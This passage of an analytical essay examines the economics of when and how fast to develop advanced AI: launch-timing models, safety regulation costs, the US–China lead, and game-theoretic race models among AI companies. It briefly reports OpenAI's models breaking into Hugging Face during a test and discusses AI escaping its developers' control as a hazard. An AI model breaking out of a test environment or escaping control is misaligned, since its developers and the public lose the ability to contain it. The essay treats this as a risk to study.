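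Private firms adopt the technology too fast in this model because they bear only part of the damage it causes. For example, a social media company might profit from AI-generated disinformation that harms democracy. A separate tax for each sector could correct this. If the government can't set such taxes, it can still help by banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk is low enough.

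Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns at the same speed however many sectors use the technology. But if most faults appear only in wide use, slow adoption delays their discovery as well as the harm they cause. Slow adoption is also less valuable if adoption is easy to reverse. The economist Joshua Gans (2024) suggests that governments make it easier to reverse by reforming institutions and infrastructure. A hospital that kept staff who could work without AI, for instance, could drop a faulty system more quickly.

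### Swift to harbour, slow to berth

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) counts years of life instead of dollars and reaches a conclusion much more favourable to fast development. He compares superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, since about 170,000 people die every day without it. He takes the average person to have 40 years left. If superintelligence kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. If launching it carries a risk x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any risk below 97 per cent.

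That calculation compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom's next model allows for waiting while researchers make the system safer. People die of ordinary illness and old age during each year of waiting, so the best time to launch is when another year of safety work would save fewer lives than would be lost by waiting.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
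| 1% | None | 50% |
| 10% | About 9 years | 19% |
| 50% | About 4 years | 3% |

These figures follow from his formula without discounting. Slow safety progress favours an early launch because waiting achieves little, and very fast progress also favours one because the work is soon done. If people care less about distant years, the best wait is longer because the centuries of extra life count for less.

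Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest after developers have built a system capable of AGI but before they deploy it, because researchers can then study the system itself. He therefore suggests moving quickly to that point and then, in many cases, pausing for months or a few years ("swift to harbor, slow to berth"). By this reasoning, a month of tests before release is worth more than a month's delay in early training. But he assumes that researchers can study the finished system safely. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, and a much more capable system might do something worse during the pause.

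The mathematician Olle Häggström calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances, and in *Full speed ahead* he counts Bostrom's paper as part of that case. Bostrom says his models don't support any particular policy. He lists ways a pause could backfire, such as moving the work to less careful states or military programmes, or becoming permanent.

### Whose lives count

Bostrom considers only people alive today. In a note accompanying the paper online, he says he had planned to study the timing that would minimise extinction risk but left it out for length. Counting future people could change the answer a great deal, because extinction would prevent all their lives. In Jones's main spending case, giving weight to one future generation the size of today's population raises the best level of spending from 15.8 to 29.5 per cent of GDP.

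Concern for the future, however, does not always favour caution. With a γ of 2 and infinite consumption, Jones's planner accepts a 7.1 per cent risk, or 3.1 per cent if it discounts the future less. But if AI also halves the death rate, the same change in discounting raises the acceptable risk from 30 to 91 per cent. The birth rate in the model stays the same, so a lower death rate makes the population grow indefinitely, and the planner counts each extra life as a benefit. Someone who thinks preventing extinction matters more than enlarging the population can reject this result but still use the method.

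In models of when to launch AI, gambling can be rational even when deaths from ordinary causes are not the main concern. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighs the danger of launching AI against the other catastrophic risks that build up during a delay. He was surprised by how easily accepting an AI risk of a few per cent could be rational for humanity. He also warns that people who value only their own survival have reason to accept more risk, so better safety techniques might encourage them to launch sooner.

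All these calculations add up benefits and harms regardless of who receives them. Bostrom notes that his risk figure could also represent the share of people who die. Under his simple model, a launch certain to kill 96 per cent of humanity would then be acceptable, because the surviving 4 per cent would live long enough to raise the average length of life. His later models give more weight to the worse off and less to each additional year of a long life, but none includes a right not to be sacrificed. Jones likewise treats a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 10 per cent of people, but acknowledges that many consider extinction worse.

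People alive now also have different interests. With a γ of 2 and AI growth of 10 per cent, an American who consumes half the national average has a v of 2.5 and should accept an annual extinction risk of up to 4 per cent, while one who consumes twice the average has a v of 13 and should refuse even 1 per cent. Bostrom similarly finds that the old, the sick and the poor have most to gain from an early launch, but this is true only if the benefits reach them. In Jones's model, growth raises everyone's consumption equally, whereas the profits of AI companies go first to their shareholders. Poorer people would then bear the full risk for a much smaller gain, and the calculation that they should favour speed would no longer apply.

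### One planner, no rivals

The probability of catastrophe is the most disputed number in these models. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 published AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question. That is many times the risk required to justify spending in the main case, but it is opinion about an event with no precedent. Better estimates would help most near the thresholds. A government that thinks the annual risk is somewhere between 0.1 and 5 per cent can't use the 1.67 per cent limit to decide whether to run the AI, though it can justify substantial spending on safety over most of that range.

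The models also assume that one planner decides for everybody. *Modifying Jones AI Dilemma Model*, a commentary on the 2023 paper, calls this "a big if". The assumption matters because a government with a rival can argue, as companies do, that it should consider only marginal risk, the danger that its own AI adds.

Suppose, using invented figures, that either of two states' AI would alone create an extinction risk of 1 per cent a year, and that both together would create a risk of 1.2 per cent. If each state expects the other to continue, it counts only the 0.2 points that its own AI adds. With a γ of 2 and growth of 10 per cent, states following Jones's rule would then each continue for about 20 years, and together they would run a 21 per cent risk of extinction. A single planner for both states, valuing life and growth exactly as they do, would count the full 1.2 per cent and stop after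 about three years, at a risk of about 3 per cent. This difference arises even though neither state is trying to get ahead of the other.

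## Whether safety rules cost growth and national lead

Under the earlier rule for a worthwhile delay, Δp × L > C + Δq × V, a delay has two drawbacks for a government with a rival: the forgone benefits (C) and the added risk of losing the lead (Δq × V). Developers and officials often claim that safety rules make both large, and *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) collects examples. When the White House asked for advice on its AI action plan in March 2025, OpenAI warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". Google complained that policymakers had dwelt on AI's risks and often ignored how misguided rules could harm innovation and competitiveness. A month earlier, Vice President Vance had told the Paris summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off.

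Warnings that safety rules will reduce growth and weaken a country's lead combine two effects that can occur separately. A rule can cost a company money without slowing its research, and it can slow the company without changing which country leads. There are also good reasons to think the conflict is smaller than the warnings imply. Careful developers already do much of what the rules require, China regulates its own companies, and a serious accident could delay a country more than a review that would have prevented it.

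### Mutually assured deregulation

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the policy of giving up oversight to win the AI race. He accepts national security as the goal but thinks deregulation can serve it only if three premises are all true: a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, rules slow developers enough to matter, and arriving first adds more security than hurried development takes away. He rejects all three. He argues that if every state drops its safeguards because the others might, all of them become more vulnerable and none gains a lasting advantage.

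Supporters of racing expect a lead to last because frontier data centres cost billions of dollars, export controls keep the best chips from rivals, and customers find it expensive to switch models. Abiri replies that the American lead shrank despite these advantages. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese model fell from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. The United States had about ten times China's AI computing power and attracted almost 12 times as much private AI investment in 2024. But knowledge spread through published models and researchers who changed jobs. The price of running a model of a given quality also fell 280-fold in about two years, which helped narrow the gap.

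This is good evidence that a temporary sacrifice can't give a country a permanent lead, but weaker evidence that speed doesn't matter. On one widely used test of general knowledge, the gap between the two countries' best models fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in a year, but scores on such a test bunch together as models approach full marks. A supporter of racing can also reply that if leads are short, a country has to keep renewing them, so each lost month uses up a larger share of the lead.

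Abiri uses China to test whether rules slow developers enough to matter. Baidu waited about six months for a mandatory security assessment of its chatbot, ERNIE Bot. After officials standardised the paperwork, most leading Chinese models cleared the process within weeks. So American companies do not face unregulated rivals in China. But Baidu's wait also shows that a new and badly organised review can take six months, which is as long as some estimates of the entire American lead.

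On security, Abiri looks at misinformation and cyberattacks in the near term, biological weapons in the medium term, and AI that nobody controls in the long term. In each case, he argues, a country that rushes gives adversaries the same dangerous capabilities a few months later, and has fewer safeguards when they arrive. He describes this as accepting permanent risks for temporary benefits. His conclusion depends on how a country uses its lead, because a few months are valuable if banks and water companies spend them repairing software. His argument is also strongest against dropping oversight altogether, which few governments propose. Even the Trump administration's plan keeps some testing. Someone could agree with Abiri that safeguards are needed and still think a six-month ban on training would do more harm than good.

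### Radical optionality

The legal scholars Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, try to avoid the conflict by choosing only measures that cost developers very little. Governments would refrain from heavy rules for now and build up the staff, information and legal powers they would need to regulate well later. The proposal depends on four assumptions:

- within ten years, AI may change society at least as much as the industrial revolution did
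- nobody can yet say what such systems will do or how best to control them
- a technology with such military importance will eventually need some government oversight
- governments need years to build the institutions to provide it

If all four are true, a government that waits for proof of danger will start too late, but detailed rules written today will probably regulate the wrong things. Winter and Bullock's example of such a rule is a 1992 American law on home taping that the personal computer made obsolete almost at once. Their proposal is "radical" in its spending, because it would have governments commit almost unlimited money and political effort to preparation. Most of the cost would therefore fall on taxpayers.

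Much of the programme concerns information. Companies would publish what they could without revealing trade secrets and send sensitive details to a federal agency in confidence. Auditors would check whether a company followed its safety plan and whether the plan was good enough. The law would protect employees who reported serious dangers to the government, even if their employer had broken no law. The government would also test models itself, write security standards that companies must meet to get federal contracts, and keep a reserve of private experts for emergencies.

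Rules would have to be easy to update. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its underlying model. An agency could have revised the bill's definition of a covered model much faster than the legislature. Lawmakers can also write "if-then" rules, which take effect only when a specified event occurs, such as a model showing a dangerous ability.

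This approach could still be too slow. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* points out that almost three years passed between the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 and California's adoption of SB 53, a relatively light transparency law. The article criticises Amodei's earlier plan to require disclosure first and add binding rules later, but the objection also applies to Winter and Bullock. By June 2026, Amodei had concluded that preserving optionality was not enough.

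Officials could learn from the information measures that a model was dangerous, but the measures would not give them the power to stop it. Winter and Bullock leave out broader emergency powers because a government could use them against its opponents. An if-then rule could provide some of the missing power, but lawmakers would have to agree in advance on the trigger and the restriction, which requires some of the foresight that Winter and Bullock say governments lack.

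Strict safety rules can still be burdensome even though some lighter measures are not. A rule that holds back training or release causes delay by design, as Amodei acknowledged when he called his own company's delay substantial. Winter and Bullock oppose strict licensing partly because of such delays. They show that a government can learn much more about frontier AI with little harm to innovation, but they leave open whether the dangers justify limits that do harm it.

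### What compliance costs

Estimates of the EU AI Act's cost differ mainly over how many companies would bear it. In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank whose parent organisation receives funding from technology companies, predicted that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and cut AI investment by almost a fifth. CEPS, a Brussels think tank that had helped prepare the European Commission's own cost study, objected that the Center had misused the study's figures. The additional costs applied only to high-risk uses, such as sorting job applicants, and only companies that did none of the required work already would bear them in full.

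Both calculations predate the EU's duties for general-purpose models, so neither can establish what the frontier rules cost. Compliance estimates also leave out losses from delay. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* reports complaints that the Act delays access to the newest models for Europe's 450 million people. If a useful model arrives three months late, European companies lose three months of its benefits, no matter how little its developer spent on compliance.

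The largest published figure for American state laws, CCIA's $600 billion, is of little help because it depends on assumed gains from faster adoption. Winter and Bullock consider the frontier laws of California and New York light because they mainly require documents that leading developers were already producing voluntarily. They say a reporting rule proposed under Biden would have amounted to about five companies each sending one email every few months. That description understates the work of preparing the reports, but companies would have run many of the underlying tests anyway.

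Compliance spending matters little at the frontier, as a rough calculation shows. Anthropic earned $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq 100* (2026), or about $122 million a day. If safety laws cost it a hypothetical $50 million a year, it would earn that back in less than half a day, but the same bill could close a start-up. Abiri concedes that something similar happened in American banking after the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which raised the industry's costs by more than $50 billion a year. Ninety per cent of small banks reported higher compliance costs, and many stopped offering some mortgages. Exemptions for smaller developers, like those in SB 53, therefore protect growth more than a modest cut in paperwork for the largest companies would.

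### Evidence from earlier regulation

The EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, took effect in 2018 and is the usual example of rules that harm innovation. Abiri relies on the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who attributes most of Europe's technology gap to fragmented capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration policy and inflexible labour markets. Those factors may explain why Europe was already behind, but they don't show that the privacy law was harmless. The economist Rebecca Janssen and three colleagues found in 2022 that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared after the law took effect, and that new ones appeared at half the previous rate. Bradford also accepts that compliance can be expensive for small firms. But most app makers are small, so their experience is a poor guide to laws that apply mainly to companies with more than $500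 million in revenue.

Abiri's favourable examples come from finance, medicine and cars. Britain's financial regulator lets companies try new products under its supervision in a "regulatory sandbox". Those that took part won authorisation 40 per cent faster than usual and raised 15 per cent more funding. In the United States, Congress began reforms in 1992 by letting the Food and Drug Administration charge companies fees to pay for reviewers. The median review time for a new drug then fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9.

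Both cases compare a well-run regulator with a slower one, and neither measures what is lost by having a regulator at all. They are a good argument for funding the agencies that would test AI models and setting them deadlines. But even a 9.9-month wait, as in the faster drug review, could use up a country's entire lead in AI if its developers had to stop work in the meantime.

California's requirement that carmakers sell zero-emission vehicles is a better example of a rule that encouraged innovation. Abiri credits it with helping to create Tesla and cites a review of 58 studies to support his view that environmental rules tend to encourage innovation. But the rule created demand for a new product, and Tesla earned money by selling surplus credits to other carmakers. A duty to test AI models creates demand for testing and security, but it adds less to demand for the models themselves unless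 customers will pay more for reliable ones.

One of Abiri's figures has little bearing on AI because it concerns the market for digital assets such as cryptocurrencies. He reports that 57 per cent of institutional investors named clear regulation as the main thing that would help that market grow.

### How investors reacted to a delay

Anthropic's shares rose by $14.57, or 15.9 per cent, to $106.45 on 30 November 2026, the day the company announced that it would delay pretraining its next model to improve safety. The price would probably have fallen if investors had thought the delay would badly damage the company. The rise looks like evidence that safety and profit are compatible, but it could have several other explanations.

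EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI's Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares had already risen about 11 per cent on the previous Friday and more than 3 per cent before trading opened on Monday. Index funds also had to buy the shares that Monday because MSCI was adding the company to its indexes. Other technology shares rose too. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026) reports that the Nasdaq Composite index rose 1.45 per cent that day and that the data-storage companies Seagate and Western Digital each gained more than 10 per cent.

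Index buying may not be the explanation either. Reuters' *Anthropic secures Nasdaq 100 spot after volatile post-IPO ride* (2026) reports that SpaceX's shares fell nearly 7 per cent the day they joined the Nasdaq 100 in July.

To isolate the effect of an announcement, economists usually study how a share moved with the market over the preceding months, then treat any movement that this pattern doesn't explain as the market's response. This method doesn't work for Anthropic, because 30 November was only its seventh day of trading. The 15.9 per cent rise is also unremarkable given how widely the price had swung before the announcement. Anthropic sold its shares at $83, they opened at $111.50 on 19 November, and they then fell below $83 before recovering.

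The delay was also not entirely news, because Anthropic's prospectus had disclosed a delay of more than a month. Investors might also have welcomed the announcement for reasons unrelated to safety. In Tom's Hardware, Kristy Loke, a researcher at King's College London, calls the timing of American companies' calls for slower development "very suspicious", because cheaper Chinese open-weight models were undercutting them. An investor who expected the essay to lead to rules against those competitors had a reason to buy. The price shows at most that the announcement did not cause a visible sell-off. It does not measure the effect on the whole economy or on the American lead.

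### How long the American lead is

Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, which is more an upper limit than an average. He has a stake in this estimate, since he wants the United States to slow down without falling behind. In January 2026, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI models, independently found that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023.

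The gap is shorter for open-weight models. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, estimated in September 2026 that they were just over four months behind the leading closed American models, according to Tom's Hardware. Epoch has also put this gap at about four months. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, but the gap is only a rough measure of China's position, because Chinese companies can keep better models to themselves and some open-weight models come from other countries. It is more useful for judging how soon criminals and small states will be able to run something close to today's best model.

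Each of these figures covers only some kinds of advantage. The United States leads by much more in computing power than in model performance, and a country can lead in chatbots while trailing in factory robots or drones. A lead in finished models is also weak evidence of who would be ahead after a breakthrough in training methods.

### What a six-week delay uses up

If all American frontier developers paused development for six weeks and recovered none of the lost time, while China's developers continued at their usual speed, the American lead would shrink by six weeks.

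| Estimated lead | Basis | Share used by six weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Just over 4 months | Mozilla, over open-weight models | About a third |
| 6 months | Amodei's lower figure, over Chinese models | 23% |
| 7 months | Epoch's average, over Chinese models | 20% |
| 12 months | Amodei's upper figure, over Chinese models | 12% |

The loss from Anthropic's delay is probably smaller, because its American rivals could keep training and Anthropic expected to recover some of the time. Chinese developers may also slow a little, because they learn from the models and methods that American developers release. If all American developers paused for six weeks but recovered two, and Chinese developers slowed by one, the American lead would shrink by three weeks, which is 6 to 12 per cent of a lead of six to 12 months.

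How much a permanent rule reduces a country's lead could depend heavily on whether developers may keep working during reviews. If every new model needed a six-week safety review and a company could start building the next model during it, each release would come six weeks late, but the delay would not grow. If the company had to stop work during each review, it would lose 24 weeks over four generations of models, almost all of a six-month lead. A government that wants to protect its lead should therefore let reviews overlap with development wherever that is safe. It is not always safe, because some of the danger comes from using an unreviewed model to build its successor.

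The share of the lead that a delay uses up also differs from Δq, the added chance of losing the lead. Suppose the American lead at the moment that matters most is equally likely to be any length from zero to 12 months. A six-week loss changes who is ahead only if the lead would have been shorter than six weeks, so it raises the rival's chance of being ahead by about 12 percentage points. If the lead is certain to be at least six months, the same loss doesn't raise that chance. With the invented values used earlier, $10 billion for C and $10 trillion for both L and V, the delay must cut the probability of catastrophe by about 12 points to be justified in the first case, and by only 0.1 points in the second.

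A country can delay most safely while its lead is long. But Bostrom expects safety research to achieve the most once a very capable system exists, and by then the lead may be short.

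## Whether one company can slow down alone

If one developer pauses alone, its country loses little of its lead, but the developer itself may lose a lot. Its chief executive can therefore believe that the whole industry is moving dangerously fast and still decline to slow down. A company that develops advanced AI early keeps the profits and market position, while most of the danger it adds falls on other people (the hazard externality).

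Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting no matter what the other does, but both would be better off if neither did. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, argued that to survive, "we must coordinate to slow down".

Competition does not always reduce safety. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, Mark Zuckerberg argued that developers have a strong incentive to fix their models because consumers will never buy a dangerous product. Tsoy's *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) partly supports him. In its model, several companies build products on the same language model, and competition generally leads them to spend more on preventing accidents than would maximise the industry's profit. But the paper considers harms such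 as toxic replies and bad advice, and leaves out catastrophes. Customers can leave a travel agency whose chatbot is rude, but switching to a more careful company would not protect them from a catastrophe caused by another.

Economists trace the catastrophic version of the problem to "Racing to the Precipice" (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In their model, several teams each decide how much safety to give up for speed. The chance of disaster depends on the winner's precautions, so a cautious team does not reduce the risk if it loses the race.

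### A model with three companies

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, numerically models a race between three companies during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses what share of its computing power to devote to making models more capable, spends 5 per cent on safety research, and uses the rest to serve customers. Their computing power doubles every six months.

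Any one of the three companies' systems can cause a catastrophe that destroys the value of all three. Slower development gives safety research more time, and each extra month of research cuts the danger at every later stage by about 8 per cent. But delay also prolongs exposure to dangerous systems already in use. If safety research produced no useful knowledge, delay would only prolong that exposure, and neither racing companies nor a common rule would slow development.

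Gan measures danger by cumulative hazard, which adds up the monthly rates of catastrophe over the whole period. A cumulative hazard of 0.12, for example, means a probability of about 11 per cent. Let V be the amount by which cumulative hazard would fall if every company took one more month. A company deciding for itself accepts the month only if

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

The symbols, with Gan's values, are:

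- N, the number of companies: 3
- r, the monthly discount rate, or how much value a company loses by receiving its profits a month later: 0.25 per cent
- κ, how strongly the commercial prize depends on arriving early: 0.075, so that a year's head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by 2.5
- π, the prize's share of everything the companies stand to gain: 0.5

An example with invented sums shows where the formula comes from. If no catastrophe occurs, each of three companies will be worth $100 billion, and one of them will also win a prize of $300 billion. Each has an equal chance of winning, so each has an expected value of $200 billion. If one company takes a month longer than its rivals, its chance of the prize falls by about 1.7 percentage points, which costs it $5 billion. Receiving its profits later costs another $0.5 billion, bringing the total loss to 2.75 per cent of its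 expected value. Cumulative hazard falls by only a third of V, because the other two companies' systems are as dangerous as before. The month is therefore worthwhile only if V is at least three times 2.75 per cent, or about 8.3 per cent.

Under a common rule, all three companies delay together. None falls behind the others, and hazard falls by the whole of V, so a month's delay is worthwhile if V is at least 0.25 per cent. If the probability of catastrophe is 75 per cent, racing companies would refuse a shared month's delay unless it lowered that figure to about 73 per cent, whereas under the common rule a fall to 74.94 per cent would be enough.

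### What a company gains and loses by slowing

The first three rows below show Gan's main results. The last column, the final row and the rivals' 20 months follow from his formulas and the invented sums above.

| What the companies do | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe | Expected value of a company |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three race | 18 months | 75% | $48 billion |
| One slows alone | 69 months, or 20 for its rivals | 57% | $38 billion for the one that slows |
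| All three follow the common rule | 69 months | 6% | $158 billion |
| One breaks the rule and races | 18 months, or 69 for its rivals | 39% | $224 billion for the one that races |

In Gan's model of a race between three companies, a company that slows down alone makes everyone more likely to survive, but its own chance of winning drops from one in three to about 1 per cent, and its expected value falls by about a fifth. If all three slow down, each company's expected value is more than three times what it is in the race. But each could then gain about another 40 per cent by racing while the others stayed slow, so Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge on speed would not hold.

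One company's restraint achieves 27 per cent of the risk reduction that the common rule would. Its rivals slow down too, but they only cut the share of their computing power they use for capability research from 50 per cent to 35 per cent. If they had stayed at 50 per cent, the risk would have been about 61 per cent instead of 57, so most of the improvement comes from the restrained company's own system.

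The common rule is extremely strict, limiting capability research to 0.06 per cent of computing power. But computing power keeps doubling, so after 69 months even that share is more than three times what a racing company used at the start. A rule that delayed arrival by at most 12 months would lower the risk only to 47 per cent. Gan also chooses the pace that is best for the companies, ignoring benefits to customers and most of the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else. The model therefore cannot show that 69 months is the right pace for society.

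### If the risk is lower

All these figures are illustrative. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 per cent risk from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also assumes that racing companies use half their computing power for capability research, then picks the value of κ that would make them do so. The model therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be to explain such a race, but not whether companies are racing that hard.

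Gan repeats the calculation with a 25 per cent risk at full speed.

| | Risk of 75% at full speed | Risk of 25% at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Risk under the common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Reduction in risk from the common rule | 69 points | 21 points |
| Smallest V for which a racing company accepts a month's delay | 8.3% | 1.7% |
| The same, as a multiple of the common rule's figure | 33 | 6.9 |
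| Contest's average share of the extra risk from racing | 65% | 44% |

The common rule still removes most of the risk, but the risk is smaller to begin with. If one company slowed to the common-rule pace and its rivals did not respond, the risk would fall from 25 per cent to about 18.5 per cent.

The last row matters for choosing a remedy. If a lottery awarded the prize, a company couldn't improve its chances by moving faster, but it would still ignore most of the hazard it created for the others. The contest and this hazard externality reinforce each other, so Gan calculates the effect of removing the contest first and of removing it second, then averages the results. At the lower risk, the externality explains more of the problem than the contest does, so in that case a policy that made companies pay for the danger they add would address the larger cause.

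In the lower-risk case, however, Gan has to make the contest so weak to keep companies racing at the same speed that a year's head start multiplies a company's odds by only about 1.12. That seems low for an industry in which companies worry about losing a few months. If a head start were worth as much as in the main case, the companies would race faster. When the full-speed risk is below about 11.8 per cent, no value of κ produces the assumed pace, because discounting and the hazard externality alone push companies beyond it. The medians in surveys of AI researchers, at 5 to 10 per cent, are below that threshold.

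### Audits and open publication

The White House Accord does not slow the race in Gan's model because it sets no limit on speed, so a company gains as much from going faster as it did before. The Accord's audits could still push companies to do more safety research. If every company raised its safety share from 5 to 25 per cent of computing power, the racing risk would fall from 75 to 53.6 per cent. The companies would respond to the extra safety by spending all their remaining computing power on capability research, leaving none for customers. A common rule on speed, with the same safety share, would cut the risk to 4.1 per cent.

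Gan does not measure how well the audits would work. An auditor who persuaded a board to halt a dangerous training run would slow that company directly. But if the board knew that a rival would continue, the halt would hurt the company as much as any other delay.

Complete publication has a much larger effect. If every company immediately published each discovery about capabilities, all of them would work from the same frontier and none could get ahead. Each company's research would also speed up everyone's progress, so the company would have to consider the full effect of its research on the shared hazard. Companies would then slow to the coordinated pace without a rule requiring it.

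Actual open releases are less complete than Gan assumes, because a company can publish late, keep its best methods private or publish only a finished model. Gan also leaves out that foreign rivals can read the results. His hazard represents AI that escapes its developers' control, so the calculation omits the help that publication would give criminals. That help could be large for a model as good at hacking as Mythos.

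### Whether rivals follow

In Gan's model, each company chooses one research share and keeps it for the whole takeoff, so it cannot start slowly, watch its rivals and speed up if one of them cheats. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can do this, and finds that profit-seeking companies can sometimes restrain each other without a government.

In the model, safety knowledge rises at a steady speed g, between 0 and 1, where 1 is the fastest a company can develop. There is no danger while the leading company stays at or below the level that safety knowledge supports. Beyond that level, the danger grows or stays constant as the gap widens. "Pacing" means that companies advance no faster than safety knowledge does, and the leader waits if necessary while the other company catches up. A company's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and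 its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β.

A company that races instead of pacing advances faster by 1 − g. If its rival would match it either way, racing raises its profits by (1 − g)(α − β), since the rival's extra progress cancels part of the gain. If the rival will race regardless, slowing down lowers the company's profits by (1 − g)α. Fudenberg and Koh use these two amounts as limits to compare with the effective hazard, a single rate that summarises the danger of racing. For example, with g at 0.5, α at 2 and β at 1, the limits are 0.5 and 1.

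| Effective hazard | Result |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | The companies race, and pacing together does not last |
| From 0.5 to 1 | Both racing and pacing can last |
| Above 1 | Pacing can last, but constant racing cannot |

In the middle range, the outcome depends on what each company expects of the other. In one example, a company with a slight lead slows down until its rival catches up. If the rival then slows down too, both become safe. If the rival keeps racing, the leader earns about 1.5 per cent less than if it had raced from the start. This loss is small, but it means the leader needs some reason to expect cooperation. Above the upper limit, a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

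OpenAI's quick promise to match Anthropic's embedded evaluators is some evidence that companies respond to one another. But admitting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up months of training. Fudenberg and Koh also assume that both companies know how much capability is safe, but real companies do not know this. A company that believed its models were harmless would think it was keeping to a safe pace even when its rival thought it was racing.

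Secrecy makes cooperation harder. If a company's internal progress stays hidden for a time L, it can gain a lead of L × (1 − g) before its rival reacts. If L is six months and g is 0.5, the lead equals three months of racing. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators such as METR could shorten this delay, so a company might benefit from revealing its own progress. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that danger grows when teams know more about one another's capabilities. In their model each team chooses only once, so it can use the information to reduce its own precautions but not to punish a rival for cheating.

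*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies companies that must divide scarce resources between speed and safety. One of its more hopeful results, explained in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, is that if a company can convincingly commit to caution, its rivals should slow down too, and all of them may end up better off. In Gan's model, rivals slow down in response to a small act of restraint only if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times what each company will be worth without it, where N is the number of companies. Otherwise they speed up or do nothing. With three companies, the prize must be more than three times that amount, and at exactly three times, a small slowdown has no effect on rivals. With four companies, the prize must be more than eight times that amount.

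The commitment also has to be believable. OpenAI's charter includes an unusual promise to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first (quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, 2025). If every company trusted such promises, those that lost the race would have less to fear. But OpenAI would decide whether a rival was safety-conscious enough, so the rival could not count on its help.

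### Racing at an expected loss

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, greater danger encourages restraint. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it does not once a race is under way. His competitors, who may be companies or states, must each decide whether to deploy AGI before the other does. Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, restates the payoffs compactly. With the letters changed to avoid confusion with Gan's, they are:

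- first to deploy: (1 − S)qA − (1 − q)D − I
- second: SqA − (1 − q)D

Here A is the value of working AGI, q the chance that it is safe, S the share of the value that goes to the loser, D the loss each side suffers in a catastrophe and I the cost of deployment. The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − q)D, is the same on both lines, so it cancels out when a competitor compares going first with going second, however large D is.

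Suppose deployment costs $100 billion, AGI has a 90 per cent chance of being safe, the loser gets 10 per cent of the value and a catastrophe costs each side $10 trillion. Going first beats going second once AGI is worth more than about $139 billion, but deployment has a positive expected value for the winner only if AGI is worth at least $1.36 trillion. In the range between those values, which Tan calls the "suicide region", each side races although even the winner has an expected loss. Doubling the cost of the catastrophe would widen this region by raising its upper limit to about $2.6 trillion without changing the lower one.

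Tan's result assumes that a company prevents nothing by holding back, because its competitor will deploy an equally dangerous system. In Gan's model, each company's system adds its own share of the hazard, so delaying one system reduces the total. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can remove the danger by coordinating their pace. Tan's assumption fits a single, decisive deployment better than the present industry, in which several companies release new models every few months. Tan also predicts that disasters short of extinction will not slow the race. OpenAI's pauses after the Hugging Face break-in are evidence against a strong version of that claim, though the industry's progress still accelerated.

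Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that companies may race at an expected loss, but only when the number of companies exceeds a critical threshold. Dziuda's explanation, which resembles Tan's, is that a catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it took part, so it may as well compete and hope to win. This would explain why some chief executives warn about AI while spending billions on it. It also gives them a selfish reason to support rules that bind everyone, apart from any wish to keep out new competitors.

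Tan proposes two remedies, liability and sharing the prize. Closing the suicide region would require the company responsible to face liability of about 2D, or $20 trillion in the example. Tan thinks the threat could deter reckless deployment even if nobody could collect after an extinction. However, a company can lose no more than it owns. Sharing the prize avoids that problem, but in the example the loser would need to receive about 48 per cent of the value of AGI.

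Kapelko suggests a voluntary alternative in which an intermediary arranges for companies to share data or computing power and spends its fees on safety research. Such deals would also speed up AI development, so the scheme could backfire if the research it funded made models more capable as well as safer.

### Fewer companies or less computing power

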